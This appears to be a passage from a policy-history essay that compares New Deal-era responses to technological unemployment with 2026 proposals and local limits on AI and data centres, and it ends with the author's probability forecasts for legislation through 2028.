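### The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938

Perkins had kept her wage and hour bill in a desk drawer. In May 1937, after the Supreme Court began to uphold labour laws, Roosevelt sent a revised version to Congress, and Black sponsored it in the Senate. It proposed a minimum wage of 40 cents an hour and a maximum week of 40 hours. The Senate passed it that summer by 56 to 28, but Republicans and Southern Democrats held it up in the House Rules Committee.

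Unions were divided over the bill. Green's federation feared that a minimum wage would become the maximum, and that a government board would take over the work of union negotiators. Sidney Hillman, the clothing workers' leader, had helped to draft the bill and supported it. According to Samuel, Green used his organisation's full influence to oppose it when it reached the House floor in December 1937, and the House sent it back to committee. Perkins remarked that Congress had seen the federation and the National Association of Manufacturers "fighting cordially on the same side". A national poll in February 1938 found 67 per cent of the public in favour of the law.

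Two primary elections broke the deadlock. Lister Hill won in Alabama in January 1938 and Claude Pepper won in Florida in May, both as supporters of Roosevelt's programme. A few days after Pepper's victory, 218 House members signed a petition to force a vote. Newman reports that this took them two hours and twenty minutes. Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. It limited the working week to 44 hours in the first year, 42 in the second and 40 after that. Employers could exceed the limit if they paid time and a half, and the Act covered only about a fifth of workers.

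Hunnicutt described the law as the thirty-hour bill "with all the work-sharing teeth pulled". The Economic Policy Institute's *Celebrating 75 Years of the Fair Labor Standards Act* reports that the administration hoped to create jobs by discouraging overtime. Hunnicutt's description better fits the law's effect in 1938, when the average factory week was about 36 hours. The 44-hour limit affected the minority of firms with much longer hours and gave most others no reason to hire.

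### Public jobs and benefits in the 1930s

Congress acted on relief before it acted on hours. The table counts from the stock market crash of October 1929.

| Measure | Became law | Months after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Federal loans to states for relief and public works | July 1932 | 33 |
| Civilian Conservation Corps (conservation jobs for young men) | March 1933 | 41 |
| Recovery Act, with codes and public works | June 1933 | 44 |
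| Social Security Act, with unemployment benefits | August 1935 | 70 |
| Fair Labor Standards Act | June 1938 | 104 |

Public jobs also reached people faster than the other measures. The Civil Works Administration, which Roosevelt created by executive order in November 1933, employed about 4 million people by January 1934. The Works Progress Administration, its longer-lasting successor, employed more than 3 million at its peak in 1938. Unemployment benefits were slower because each state had to pass its own law and build up a fund. Most states did not start paying until 1938 or 1939, and millions of people who lost their jobs in the slump never received these benefits.

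These dates suggest a lag of about three years for relief, but that figure is a poor guide to the present because the timing depended more on the change of president than on any particular level of unemployment. Unemployment had passed 20 per cent well before Roosevelt took office, and Congress passed more than a dozen major laws in about the first hundred days after he did. For a forecast to the end of 2028, the make-up of Congress matters as much as the jobless rate, and the next change of president is not due until January 2029.

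Jobless benefits also have a proper base rate, because Congress has extended them many times since the war. It passed temporary programmes in 1958, 1961, 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. Of the ten recessions over those years, only the short one of 1980 brought no new programme. In eight of the ten, the law came within about 16 months of the start of the recession, and the median lag was a year. President Kennedy signed longer benefits into law in March 1961, two months before he proposed the retraining programme that followed the automation scare.

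### Shorter weeks and worker support in 2026

The modern form of the thirty-hour bill is a bill for a 32-hour week. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced one during the pandemic. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a Senate version in March 2024 and held a hearing on it that month in the committee he then chaired. Like the 1938 Act, the Sanders bill relied on overtime pay instead of banning longer weeks. It would have lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting workers' pay as a result. Neither version got a floor vote.

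The arithmetic of the 1930s also applies to these bills. A cut from 40 hours to 32 creates at most one new job for every four existing ones, and at full weekly pay it raises the cost of an hour's work by 25 per cent. An employer choosing between a customer-service worker and an AI system would then have a stronger reason to choose the AI. Supporters of a four-day week often argue that people get as much done in four days as in five. If they are right, employers lose nothing but have no reason to hire more people.

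Labour supply is the other difference from 1933. A 32-hour limit covering 60 million people would require 15 million more workers to keep output the same, but only about 7 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026, so the main effect would be less output or more overtime. Work-sharing makes economic sense only when many people are unemployed, so demand for a shorter week is likely to stay weak until unemployment is much higher.

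Most of the recent proposals offer money, training or jobs instead. Members of Congress have put forward a series of them, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that many aimed to create training programmes. The table gives the stage each main proposal reached.

| Measure | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 32-hour week (Takano, Sanders) | Lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 | Hearing, March 2024 |
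| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Raise and lengthen jobless benefits | Published draft, October 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | Tax the industry to pay for training, paid work and a stronger safety net | Bill, by September 2026 |
| Ready to Work Act (Van Hollen) | Pay for temporary jobs for the long-term unemployed | Bill, September 2026 |

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, released his plan on 23 October 2026 with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and two colleagues. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it as draft legislation, and the published text leaves the bill number blank, although Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported that senators had introduced it. By a strict test, the plan had therefore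 not yet reached the proposal stage.

The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would let people collect benefits for up to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The usual maximum now is 26 weeks, and some states offer fewer. The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks and to pay at least 75 per cent of a worker's average weekly earnings in her best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. Someone who had averaged $1,000 a week in that quarter would get at least $750 if the state maximum allowed it.

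Two other parts of the bill are meant for people the current system serves badly. A jobseeker's allowance would cover gig workers, and a new programme called Transition Wages would pay people displaced by technology for up to 26 more weeks while they retrained. States would have until January 2028 to adopt the main changes to regular benefits, so even if Congress passed the bill in 2027, many workers might see no difference until 2028.

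The draft also has a section on short-time compensation, an existing form of work-sharing that avoids Reymond's dilemma by using unemployment benefits to replace part of workers' lost pay. If a firm of 100 people has a fifth less work, it can put everyone on a four-day week instead of dismissing 20 of them. Under Wyden's formula, a worker on $1,000 a week would lose $200 in pay and receive $150 in benefits. The employer's hourly costs hardly change, and no worker loses much. This works when demand falls temporarily, but it works poorly when AI permanently takes over a fifth of the firm's work.

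A bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would charge AI companies to pay for a fund to help displaced workers. Leaders of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed it (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Both welcomed giving workers a say in how employers adopt AI, and neither called for stopping it. Green took a similar position in 1930, when he asked for a share of the gains from machines. Chris Van Hollen's bill is the closest to a New Deal jobs programme. It would create paid jobs for the 2 million long-term unemployed (Brown, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, 2026). Greg Casar's token tax bill would also pay for public jobs.

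Public opinion favours these bills. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC that Blake cites, nearly 80 per cent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. But the question didn't mention cost, and Wyden's bill faces a Finance Committee that Republicans control. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that longer benefits would not be enough if AI removed a very large number of jobs. Benefits are meant to support people until they find another job, and they run out even if there are no jobs to find.

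### How likely each measure is by the end of 2028

If a recession begins before mid-2027, there is about a three in four chance that Congress will lengthen jobless benefits by the end of 2028. The post-war record alone would suggest four in five, but AI might reduce hiring without causing an obvious recession, and Congress has usually needed one before acting. The new programme would probably be a temporary extension with few of Wyden's permanent reforms. If unemployment stays near 4 per cent, the chance of a law like Wyden's is closer to one in twenty.

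Retraining costs little and offends few people, which is why Congress passed a retraining law in 1962 but no law restricting machines. The chance of new federal money for workers displaced by AI is perhaps one in five if unemployment doesn't rise, and one in two if it rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. Large public jobs programmes are harder to pass. Congress paid for several hundred thousand local government jobs in the 1970s but has created nothing comparable in a recession since. If unemployment rises by two points, the chance of a programme with at least 100,000 federally funded jobs is about one in ten.

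A 32-hour week has less than a 1 in 100 chance of becoming federal law by then if unemployment stays low, and perhaps a 1 in 50 chance if unemployment rises by two percentage points. The Senate backed a 30-hour week when a quarter of workers had no job, but the country ended up with a 40-hour week. Another hearing is much more likely than a law, especially if the committee chair is sympathetic. If unemployment climbed towards 10 per cent, the most plausible form of work-sharing would be a subsidy for employers who shorten hours, since many states already run such programmes.

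## Forecasting limits on particular trades and places

Large employers fought both a machine tax and a thirty-hour week because either would have affected most of them. A limit on one machine, one trade or one town has fewer opponents, and its supporters often care a great deal about it. Several such limits took effect in the 1930s with little public argument. In November 2026 American towns voted for dozens of limits on the data centres that run AI. A forecaster who followed only the famous bills in Congress would have missed these limits in both periods.

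### Dial telephones and recorded music

On 22 May 1930 the Senate voted without objection to have the telephone company replace every dial telephone in the Senate's offices with a manual one within 30 days. Dial telephones saved labour because callers did not have to ask an operator for the number. Carter Glass of Virginia, who proposed the change, complained that dialling forced senators to "perform the duties of telephone operators". Clarence Dill of Washington asked why the ban did not cover the whole District of Columbia, and Glass said he hoped the company would take the hint.

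Some younger senators liked the dial, but Glass's allies blocked a proposal to let each senator choose. The company then offered telephones that worked with or without dialing, and the Senate accepted them. The Senate's historical index, *An Era of Investigations*, dates the episode to 25 June 1930, about five weeks after the first vote. Glass's resolution mentioned inconvenience and slow service but not the operators' jobs, and AT&T went on converting its exchanges.

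Theatre musicians had a much stronger case that a machine had taken their jobs. Cinemas employed orchestras to accompany silent films and began dismissing them after *The Jazz Singer* popularised synchronised sound in 1927. *Exhibitors Herald World* (1929), a trade paper for cinema owners, reported that about 5,000 musicians had lost their jobs by late 1929. That equalled about one in six of the 30,000 union members who worked in theatre orchestras. Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, told *Time* that 10,000 were out of work.

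The union spent half a million dollars on newspaper advertisements, equal to $100 for each of the 5,000 dismissed musicians. The money came from a fund that theatre musicians had paid into for 18 months. One advertisement showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* describes how, in 1930, the union founded the Music Defense League, which readers could join by sending in a form from the newspaper. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) reports that the advertisements ran in 617 American and Canadian papers and that their goal was never clear. Kelley's *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010), a union magazine's account of the dispute, reports that the musicians found the public was not on their side. The union was asking people to give up films with sound, which they enjoyed.

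The union did much better when it relied on its members instead of the public. On 1 August 1942 its next president, James Petrillo, ordered them to stop making commercial records. Nearly every professional instrumentalist belonged to the union, so the companies could not easily hire others. Decca settled in September 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, a few weeks after Petrillo refused Roosevelt's request to end the ban. The companies agreed to pay the union a fee on the records they sold, and the union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts. Records continued to replace live players, but musicians now had a share of the gains, which is roughly what William Green had asked Congress for in 1930.

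Petrillo won this in wartime, when unemployment was low and workers were hard to replace. The forecasts for taxes and public jobs depend heavily on a rise in unemployment, but union action may be more effective without one.

### Railway crews and railway jobs

Railway unions had been limiting labour-saving changes since before the First World War. Many states passed full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of people for each train. Arkansas required three brakemen on long freight trains, although air brakes had removed much of their work. The railways called the extra men useless, but the unions said they were necessary for safety. The Supreme Court accepted the safety argument in 1911 and upheld Arkansas's rules again in 1931. Such laws could last for decades. Voters repealed California's in 1964 and Washington state's in 1966.

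In 1937 the firemen's union won a similar rule by contract. A fireman's main job was to feed the boiler fire of a steam locomotive, and diesels have no such fire. Most railways nevertheless agreed to keep a fireman on their larger diesels. The railways began to get out of the agreement only after a federal arbitration board ruled for them in 1963.

Congress went further in 1933, though for a limited purpose. Its *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933* (1933) created a federal coordinator who could make competing railways share tracks and terminals to save money. The unions expected mass dismissals and obtained a minimum level of employment. No railway could use the Act to cut its workforce below the level of May 1933, except through deaths, retirements and resignations, and even those could lower the minimum by only 5 per cent a year. If a railway had 10,000 employees that May and 800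 of them died, retired or resigned within a year, it would still have to employ at least 9,500 people. A company that wilfully broke the rules faced a fine of $1,000 to $20,000 a day.

The floor covered only job cuts that resulted from action under the Act, so a railway that bought stronger locomotives and ran fewer trains could still dismiss people. But the floor removed much of the reason for sharing terminals, because most of the savings would have come from wages.

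Weeks before the floor expired in 1936, the railways and unions agreed on a replacement at Roosevelt's urging. It let railways combine their facilities if they compensated the workers who lost out, in some cases with 60 per cent of their old pay for up to five years. Payment thus replaced a ban, as it did in the recording dispute. The agreement covered companies that ran about 85 per cent of the industry and 20 of its 21 standard unions. *Time* called it the first national agreement for workers who lost jobs to "technological improvements and increased efficiency", although it applied only to consolidations.

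### Machines in the recovery programme

Roosevelt signed the railway law on the same day as the National Industrial Recovery Act, and some of the NRA codes that followed limited machinery directly. The hosiery code, quoted in the U.S. District Court case *Richmond Hosiery Mills v. Camp* (1934), allowed each plant two shifts of 40 hours a week, so its machines could run at most 80 hours. The cotton textile code had a similar limit, and mills needed official approval to add spindles or looms. *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934), the government's collected edition, lists further temporary cuts in machine hours for makers of carded yarn, wide bed sheeting and fine goods.

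These rules mostly protected manufacturers with too much equipment, though they look like protection for workers. Suppose a mill runs 100 knitting machines for 120 hours a week. Under the limit, it would need 150 machines running 80 hours to make as many stockings, with the same total hours of work. The rule spread production from busy mills to idle ones and helped to hold up prices, but it didn't make the machines use more labour. Many manufacturers therefore supported it, while mills that profited from running all night did not. Richmond Hosiery Mills challenged the limit in a federal court in Georgia. The case that ended all the codes in May 1935 concerned a code for live poultry and had nothing to do with machines (opinion on FindLaw).

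The public works part of the Act did favour labour over machines. The U.S. Congress (1933) required contracts to state that "the maximum of human labor shall be used in lieu of machinery", as long as this was practicable, economically sound and good for the public. A contractor could still use a steam shovel if digging by hand would have cost far more. The same section limited most workers to thirty hours a week "so far as practicable and feasible". Hugo Black's thirty-hour week therefore became law, but only for work the government was paying for. Congress needed no new power over private industry to set terms for its own contracts.

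### Germany's ban on cigar machines

On 15 July 1933 the Nazi government banned new cigar-rolling machines and forbade factories to restart idle ones. *Germany Leads the Attack on the Machine*, a Wellington newspaper's summary of details from the International Labour Office, available in Papers Past, gives the reasons for the ban. A machine rolled 1,000 to 1,200 cigars an hour, while a worker rolled about 70 by hand. Officials believed machines made about 80,000 cigar workers, five-sixths of the labour force, unnecessary. Many of these workers lived in villages in Westphalia and Baden and could not support themselves by farm work alone.

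The law capped output at the 1932-33 level for firms that already had machines, and ministers could lower the cap. Firms that returned to hand rolling could make as many cigars as they liked. The government set aside up to 2 million marks for firms that gave up their machines voluntarily and for the engineering companies that lost orders. It also let manufacturers install machines to test them for export, so Germany could still export machines that it banned at home. The state of Thuringia imposed a separate limit of 48 hours a week on some glass-making machines. When three manufacturers ignored it, the authorities stopped their machines altogether and fined them 1,000 marks.

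The 1933 ban on cigar machines outlived the regime. A file on a cigar factory, Landesarchiv Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Zigarrenfabrik Schwering und Hasse in Lügde*, shows officials still handling machine permits under the law between 1953 and 1958. According to *Machine Shop*, by the Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum in Baden, the ban caused German producers to fall behind their European competitors. The local producers' association had 77 manufacturing members in 1955, and 58 of them took government money to close over the next two years. The survivors had to buy second-hand machines from abroad. This is close to what Ricardo and Say had predicted for a country that restricted machines while others did not. Smokers had also moved from cigars to cigarettes, so some of the firms would probably have closed anyway.

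The case has limited value for forecasting American politics because the government had just destroyed the unions and outlawed all other parties, so nobody could campaign or vote against the ban. It is better evidence of what a strict ban does to an industry over twenty years.

### How far the narrow limits got

The table gives the furthest of the six stages that each limit reached, and counts months from the crash of October 1929.

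| Measure | Main backers | Start (months after the crash) | Furthest stage | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-crew laws | Railway unions | Before the crash | Enforcement | Voters repealed some in the 1960s |
| Advertisements against recorded music | Musicians' union | Late 1929 (0-2) | Opinion | Cinemas kept recorded sound |
| Removal of dial telephones | Senators | May 1930 (7) | Passage by one chamber | Compromise after about five weeks |
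| Human labour on public works | New Deal officials | June 1933 (44) | Law | Left contractors wide discretion |
| Railway job floor | Railway unions | June 1933 (44) | Enforcement | Expired in 1936; compensation replaced it |
| NRA limits on machine hours | Manufacturers | July 1933 (45) | Enforcement | Void from May 1935 |
| German cigar machine ban | Nazi government | July 1933 (45) | Enforcement | Lasted into the 1950s |
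| Firemen on diesel locomotives | Firemen's union | 1937 (about 88) | Contract that firms followed | Railways phased firemen out after 1963 |
| Ban on making records | Musicians' union | August 1942 (154) | Strike that changed what firms did | Fee on records by late 1944 |

Seven of the nine measures became binding in some form, whereas no machine tax became law and the thirty-hour bill for private industry passed only one chamber. Histories leave out most of the failed proposals, so seven in nine can't be used as a base rate. The lags are no more useful, since four measures cluster in the summer of 1933 because governments had changed in Washington and Berlin, and the others are scattered over decades.

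The binding measures had backers with direct control over something employers needed. Petrillo controlled the players, Congress paid for the public works, and the railway unions could threaten to stop the trains. The musicians' advertisements had no such backing. It also helped that everyone could recognise a cigar-rolling machine or count a train's crew, while the sponsors of a general machine tax could never decide what counted as a machine. In several cases, some employers, such as the hosiery mills with idle machines, also gained from the limit and so did not oppose it.

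### The data centre votes of November 2026

Political Wire reported a count of 41 local data center measures in ten states, and the industry lost all but one. Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The measures' terms differed considerably.

| Place | Result |
|---|---|
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Ban on data centres using more than 25 megawatts |
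| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Outright ban |
| Illinois, seven measures | Moratoria, restrictions or advisory votes against data centres |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Voters must approve projects costing more than $450 million |
| A community in Nevada | Refusal to allow data centres in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
| A community in New Jersey | Advisory vote against data centres |
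| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejection of extra reviews for industrial projects, the industry's only win |

A 25-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 20,000 homes, so the cap would allow a small one but not the kind AI companies now build. The Janesville measure concerned an old General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an 800-megawatt campus costing about $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

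The count of 41 includes both binding rules and advisory votes. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026), a results tracker, counted bans, power caps, zoning referendums, agreements with developers and advisory questions. An amendment to a town's charter becomes law there, while an advisory vote is closer to an opinion poll. Other counts differ slightly, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen.

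Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 per cent of voters opposed data centres and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. Ruddock, in an opinion piece sympathetic to the campaigns, adds that a network of political groups with money from the AI industry spent millions on the midterm races with little success.

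### Opposition to AI, or to a large building nearby

The reasons voters gave reporters were mostly about living near the buildings, and included water, electricity demand, noise from cooling systems and generators, and land use. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said that utility bills and data centres were the "key things that people bring up". Mahoney also describes a longer fight by Black residents against pollution, including a campaign over the xAI data centre in Memphis. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) does list the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns, alongside energy bills and land use.

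These votes were arguably ordinary local land-use politics. Janesville's rule depends on a project's cost, and Harwood's proposal covered all industrial projects. Americans have long used zoning to keep out landfills, warehouses, power lines and wind farms, and the objections to data centres are familiar. Data centres are unusually easy to oppose because they employ few people once built. The measures also had no effect on the use of AI; an accountancy firm in Granville, for example, can still replace its bookkeeper with a model running in Virginia.

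This argument has two difficulties. Some towns voted for bans before anyone had proposed a data centre there, which suggests that people were reacting to more than one building. Opposition also extends beyond the neighbours. In October 71 per cent of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and most of them can't live near a planned one. They could be worried about higher electricity bills, which a whole region shares, or they could dislike the technology companies. Matthew Rodriguez, a Texas organiser, complained to Ruddock that the people closing rural schools were "also giving billions to data centers".

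Nobody has measured these motives well. Fortune (2025) pointed out after the previous year's elections that no exit poll had asked whether data centres influenced people's votes. A better survey would ask the same voters about a data centre and about an aluminium plant that was equally large and noisy and used as much power. If they objected equally to both, AI would have little to do with their objections.

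Until someone runs such a survey, the votes should greatly raise the estimated chance of further limits on data centres but barely change the estimate for a tax on replacing workers. The votes may still matter later, because groups like Conserve Ohio have the organisation that the machine taxers lacked, with volunteers, lists of supporters and a record of winning. If many people began losing their jobs to AI, these groups could take up the issue within weeks.

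### State and local moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually to give officials time to write permanent rules. Some places have gone straight to a permanent ban. Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a data center ban in June 2026, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

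Maine has come closest to a statewide halt. Its legislature passed a bill in 2026 to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState (2026). Mills conceded that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given the effects of very large data centres in other states. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

So has Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Campaign promises to pause construction are harder to keep than to make, because governors also want the investment. A national pause is very unlikely while Donald Trump is president, because he is coming to the industry's defence (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups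 stand*, an Associated Press report from August).

### Laws that keep a person in the job

Full-crew laws have direct successors. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to keep a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, with strong support from the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Supporters of these measures mainly cited safety, as the railway unions had in Arkansas, but they plainly also wanted to protect jobs.

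Office and professional work now has similar laws. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from using AI to provide therapy and set fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. California requires a licensed clinician, not an algorithm alone, to decide when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. It also requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person. An organised profession supported each law. None of the laws needed a definition of AI precise enough for a national tax, because the state already licensed the people it was protecting.

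Governments can also restrict themselves, as Congress did on public works. A 2024 New York law limits how state agencies use automated decision systems and protects their employees from displacement. Such rules are easy to pass because the private sector has no reason to resist them, but they cover few of the jobs most exposed to AI.

### Union contracts

The closest modern parallel to Petrillo's ban is the Hollywood strikes of 2023. Film and television writers struck for 148 days. Under the contract that ended their strike, studios may use AI, but they can't treat its output as a writer's work in order to cut the writer's pay or credit, and they can't make a writer use it. Actors struck for 118 days and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Like the musicians, the writers and actors could not be replaced quickly.

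Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, who could close the ports that handle much of the country's trade, won a stricter limit. They struck for three days in October 2024, and their new contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated port equipment and ties some new machinery to hiring.

Most people whose jobs are exposed to AI have no comparable power. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and few junior programmers, customer-service staff or bookkeepers do. Customer-service staff are also easier to replace during a strike than an orchestra, since a company can send their calls abroad or to an AI system. Contract limits will therefore probably protect workers who are already well organised, but not most of those who lose their jobs first.

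### How likely further limits are by the end of 2028

More towns and counties will almost certainly restrict data centres, whether or not unemployment rises. The chance that at least one state enacts a statewide pause on large new data centres is about three in four, mostly because Maine's legislature has already voted for one and the next governor wants one. The pause would probably be temporary and have exemptions. The chance of a national pause is less than 1 in 100.

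There is about a two in five chance that at least one more state will pass a law requiring a human operator for heavy self-driving trucks. California is the most likely to do so, since Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The chance is closer to three in five if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. Even without such a shock, there is about a four in five chance that at least three more states will pass laws reserving particular decisions for licensed professionals.

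Large union contracts expire on known dates. The car workers' contracts with General Motors, Ford and Stellantis expire in April 2028, and the Teamsters' contract with UPS expires that July. There is about a four in five chance that at least one of these negotiations produces new limits on automation or AI by the end of 2028. A promise of notice, retraining or severance pay is much more likely than a ban on the technology.

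## Judging what could weaken the backlash

Most of the Americans who had pressed for taxes on machinery stopped soon after 1940. Whatever ended that backlash might also weaken a backlash against AI. By 1940 business leaders and scientists had been campaigning for machinery for seven years, federal agencies had studied technological unemployment at length, economists had a rival explanation for unemployment, and the country was rearming. These possible causes overlapped, so a forecaster has to check when each began and whether the demands weakened afterwards.

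### The campaign for machinery

In the early 1930s, some preachers and journalists who wanted to stop invention revived an English bishop's 1927 proposal for a moratorium on scientific research, as Kevles describes in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*. Early in 1933, President Hoover's Committee on Recent Social Trends warned of "grave maladjustments" unless social invention sped up or mechanical invention slowed down.

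The Century of Progress fair in Chicago was partly an answer to this mood. It opened in May 1933, the month unemployment peaked, and 400 scientists and businessmen advised on its exhibits. According to Weiner's *Physics in the Great Depression*, the official guidebook carried the slogan "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms".

In February 1934 the American Institute of Physics and a society of New York engineers held an all-day symposium called "Science Makes More Jobs", which radio stations broadcast across the country. Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, called technological unemployment a myth. Roosevelt and Einstein sent letters of support. The New York Times put the event on its front page, but then complained in an editorial that the speakers were "as helpless as the economists" about poverty amid plenty, and added that "the question of pace is all important". The physicists had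 money at stake, because governments were cutting their research budgets. Weiner notes that even some friends of science discounted their claims as special pleading.

Karl Compton, the president of MIT, conceded more in an essay of December 1938. He still thought technological unemployment was a myth for industry as a whole, but he considered it a serious problem for a town whose mill had closed. Henry Ford made no concessions in his essay for the New York Times's World's Fair edition. He opposed a tax on automation and argued that critics of machines wanted to destroy "the one thing that makes their jobs possible", according to Pessimists Archive.

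Bix calls the effort, which also included advertising, a powerful public relations campaign, but the evidence that it changed minds is poor. Philip Ickler sent the Senate his proposal for a machine tax a year after the symposium, and O'Mahoney introduced his bill in 1940. In 1941 the columnist George Peck, in *Machines Versus Jobs*, was still complaining that unions struck against new textile machinery and that men went out at night to sabotage road-making machines. Peck was a partisan and may have exaggerated, but he is unlikely to have begun a newspaper series defending the machine age if he thought his side had won.

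### Official studies and the hearings of 1940

The Works Progress Administration, the New Deal's main jobs agency, ran the National Research Project, which studied machines and employment. Its staff surveyed more than 700 factories and collected the work histories of more than 20,000 people. Irving Kaplan, the project's associate director, explained its reasoning in *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (1937).

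Kaplan doubted that anyone could count the technologically unemployed. He imagined nine men who lose their jobs to a machine. Their plant transfers two of them to other work, laying off another worker to make room for one of them. Two more find jobs at other firms, one opens a grocery, one peddles shoelaces, one falls ill and one goes on holiday. Only the ninth, who is looking for a job, clearly counts as technologically unemployed. The worker laid off to make room for a transferred man never worked at the machine. Kaplan also asked how to classify men laid off by a coal mine that would have closed without its new loading machines.

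He proposed comparing output with the labour needed for each unit of output. If output per worker rises by 20 per cent, the country must produce 20 per cent more to keep the same number of jobs. If the labour force also grows by 10 per cent, the country must produce 32 per cent more to keep unemployment from rising. The union leader R. J. Thomas, whom Bix quotes in a passage on Econlib, said that output per worker in the car industry rose by 134 per cent between 1923 and 1939 while production rose by 212 per cent, so employment grew by about 30 per cent. But in 1938 the industry built only about half as many cars as in 1929, and higher productivity reduced jobs further.

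The reasoning was sound, but it did not satisfy people who wanted a culprit. A tax on replacing workers requires identifying the workers replaced, which the government's own experts thought impossible. In the same year, a committee under the sociologist William Ogburn published the 450,000-word *Technological Trends and National Policy*. According to Old Magazine Articles' *Understanding Unemployment*, the committee judged invention neither wholly good nor wholly bad for workers.

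The Temporary National Economic Committee came closest to turning study into law. Congress created it in June 1938 to investigate the concentration of economic power, and O'Mahoney chaired it. The early sessions went well for business. In January 1939, *Time*'s *The Government Sounding Board* reported a joke that the committee could raise funds by charging businessmen to testify. According to its catalogue of hearings (Temporary National Economic Committee, 1941), the committee spent fifteen days on technology in April 1940. Witnesses discussed dial telephones, steel mills, office machines and tractors, and the committee considered proposals to regulate mechanisation and to cushion its effects.

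Edsel Ford, the president of Ford Motor Company, told the committee that workers had spent 16,428 man-days building a machine to stamp hub caps, which then did the work of 2,160 men, according to *Time*. He meant this as proof that machines create jobs before they produce anything. By his figures, though, the machine saved that much labour within eight working days. His argument about prices was much better. He said the machine had cut the cost of a hub cap from $2.50 to 12 cents, and that a Ford made without any such improvements would have cost more than $17,000. Hardly anyone would have bought a car at that price, so most of the 2,160 jobs would never have existed.

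The committee finished its work in April 1941. According to *Time*, two of its members, Leon Henderson and Isador Lubin, were too busy with defence to attend to the final recommendations, and both complained that so much evidence ought to have produced a concrete programme. This fits the idea that studies delay action until the public loses interest, but there was little to delay, because Congress had not been close to passing a machine tax before the studies began. The studies probably mattered mainly to experts, by giving them another reason to doubt that anyone could measure the problem.

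### Economists and the turn to public spending

Economists opposed machine taxes throughout the 1930s, and they blamed machines for much less unemployment than the public did. Meredith Givens thought that mechanisation might account for at most 10 to 15 per cent of joblessness, according to another passage from Bix on Econlib, and he blamed the rest on idle machines. Applied to peak unemployment in 1933, his share comes to between 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points. That is more than the two-point rise that Andrew Hall expects to set off a backlash against AI, so a cause that economists consider minor can still be large enough to change politics.

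In the late 1930s, public spending gave politicians a new way to address unemployment without arguing about machines. After unemployment jumped again in 1938, Roosevelt asked Congress for more than $3 billion in spending and loans. That October, *An Economic Program for American Democracy*, by a group of economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Keynesian case for public spending. Several contributors left their names off because they worked for the government.

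New business taxes were also becoming harder to pass. In 1936 Congress taxed profits that companies kept instead of paying out to shareholders. Businesses hated the tax, and Congress cut it back in 1938 and let it lapse in 1939. A few months later O'Mahoney proposed his labour differential tax, which was more complicated.

### War and the end of the dispute

The Second World War ended mass unemployment in the United States. Orders from the Allies and then the American government kept factories busy, the armed forces grew to about 12 million people, and unemployment fell to little more than 1 per cent by 1944. *Time* remarked sarcastically that one federal report on wasted labour had appeared just as a war boom "threatened to abolish unemployment".

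War also changed what people thought of machines. Bix found that this had begun by 1940. Labour-saving machines had looked like a threat in the Depression, but in a global crisis "they came to represent a virtue". By November 1941 Henry Wriston, the president of Brown University, was defending machines against a different charge, that they caused war, telling the Academy of Political Science that "No machine makes war" (*Government Use of the Machine in War*, 1941).

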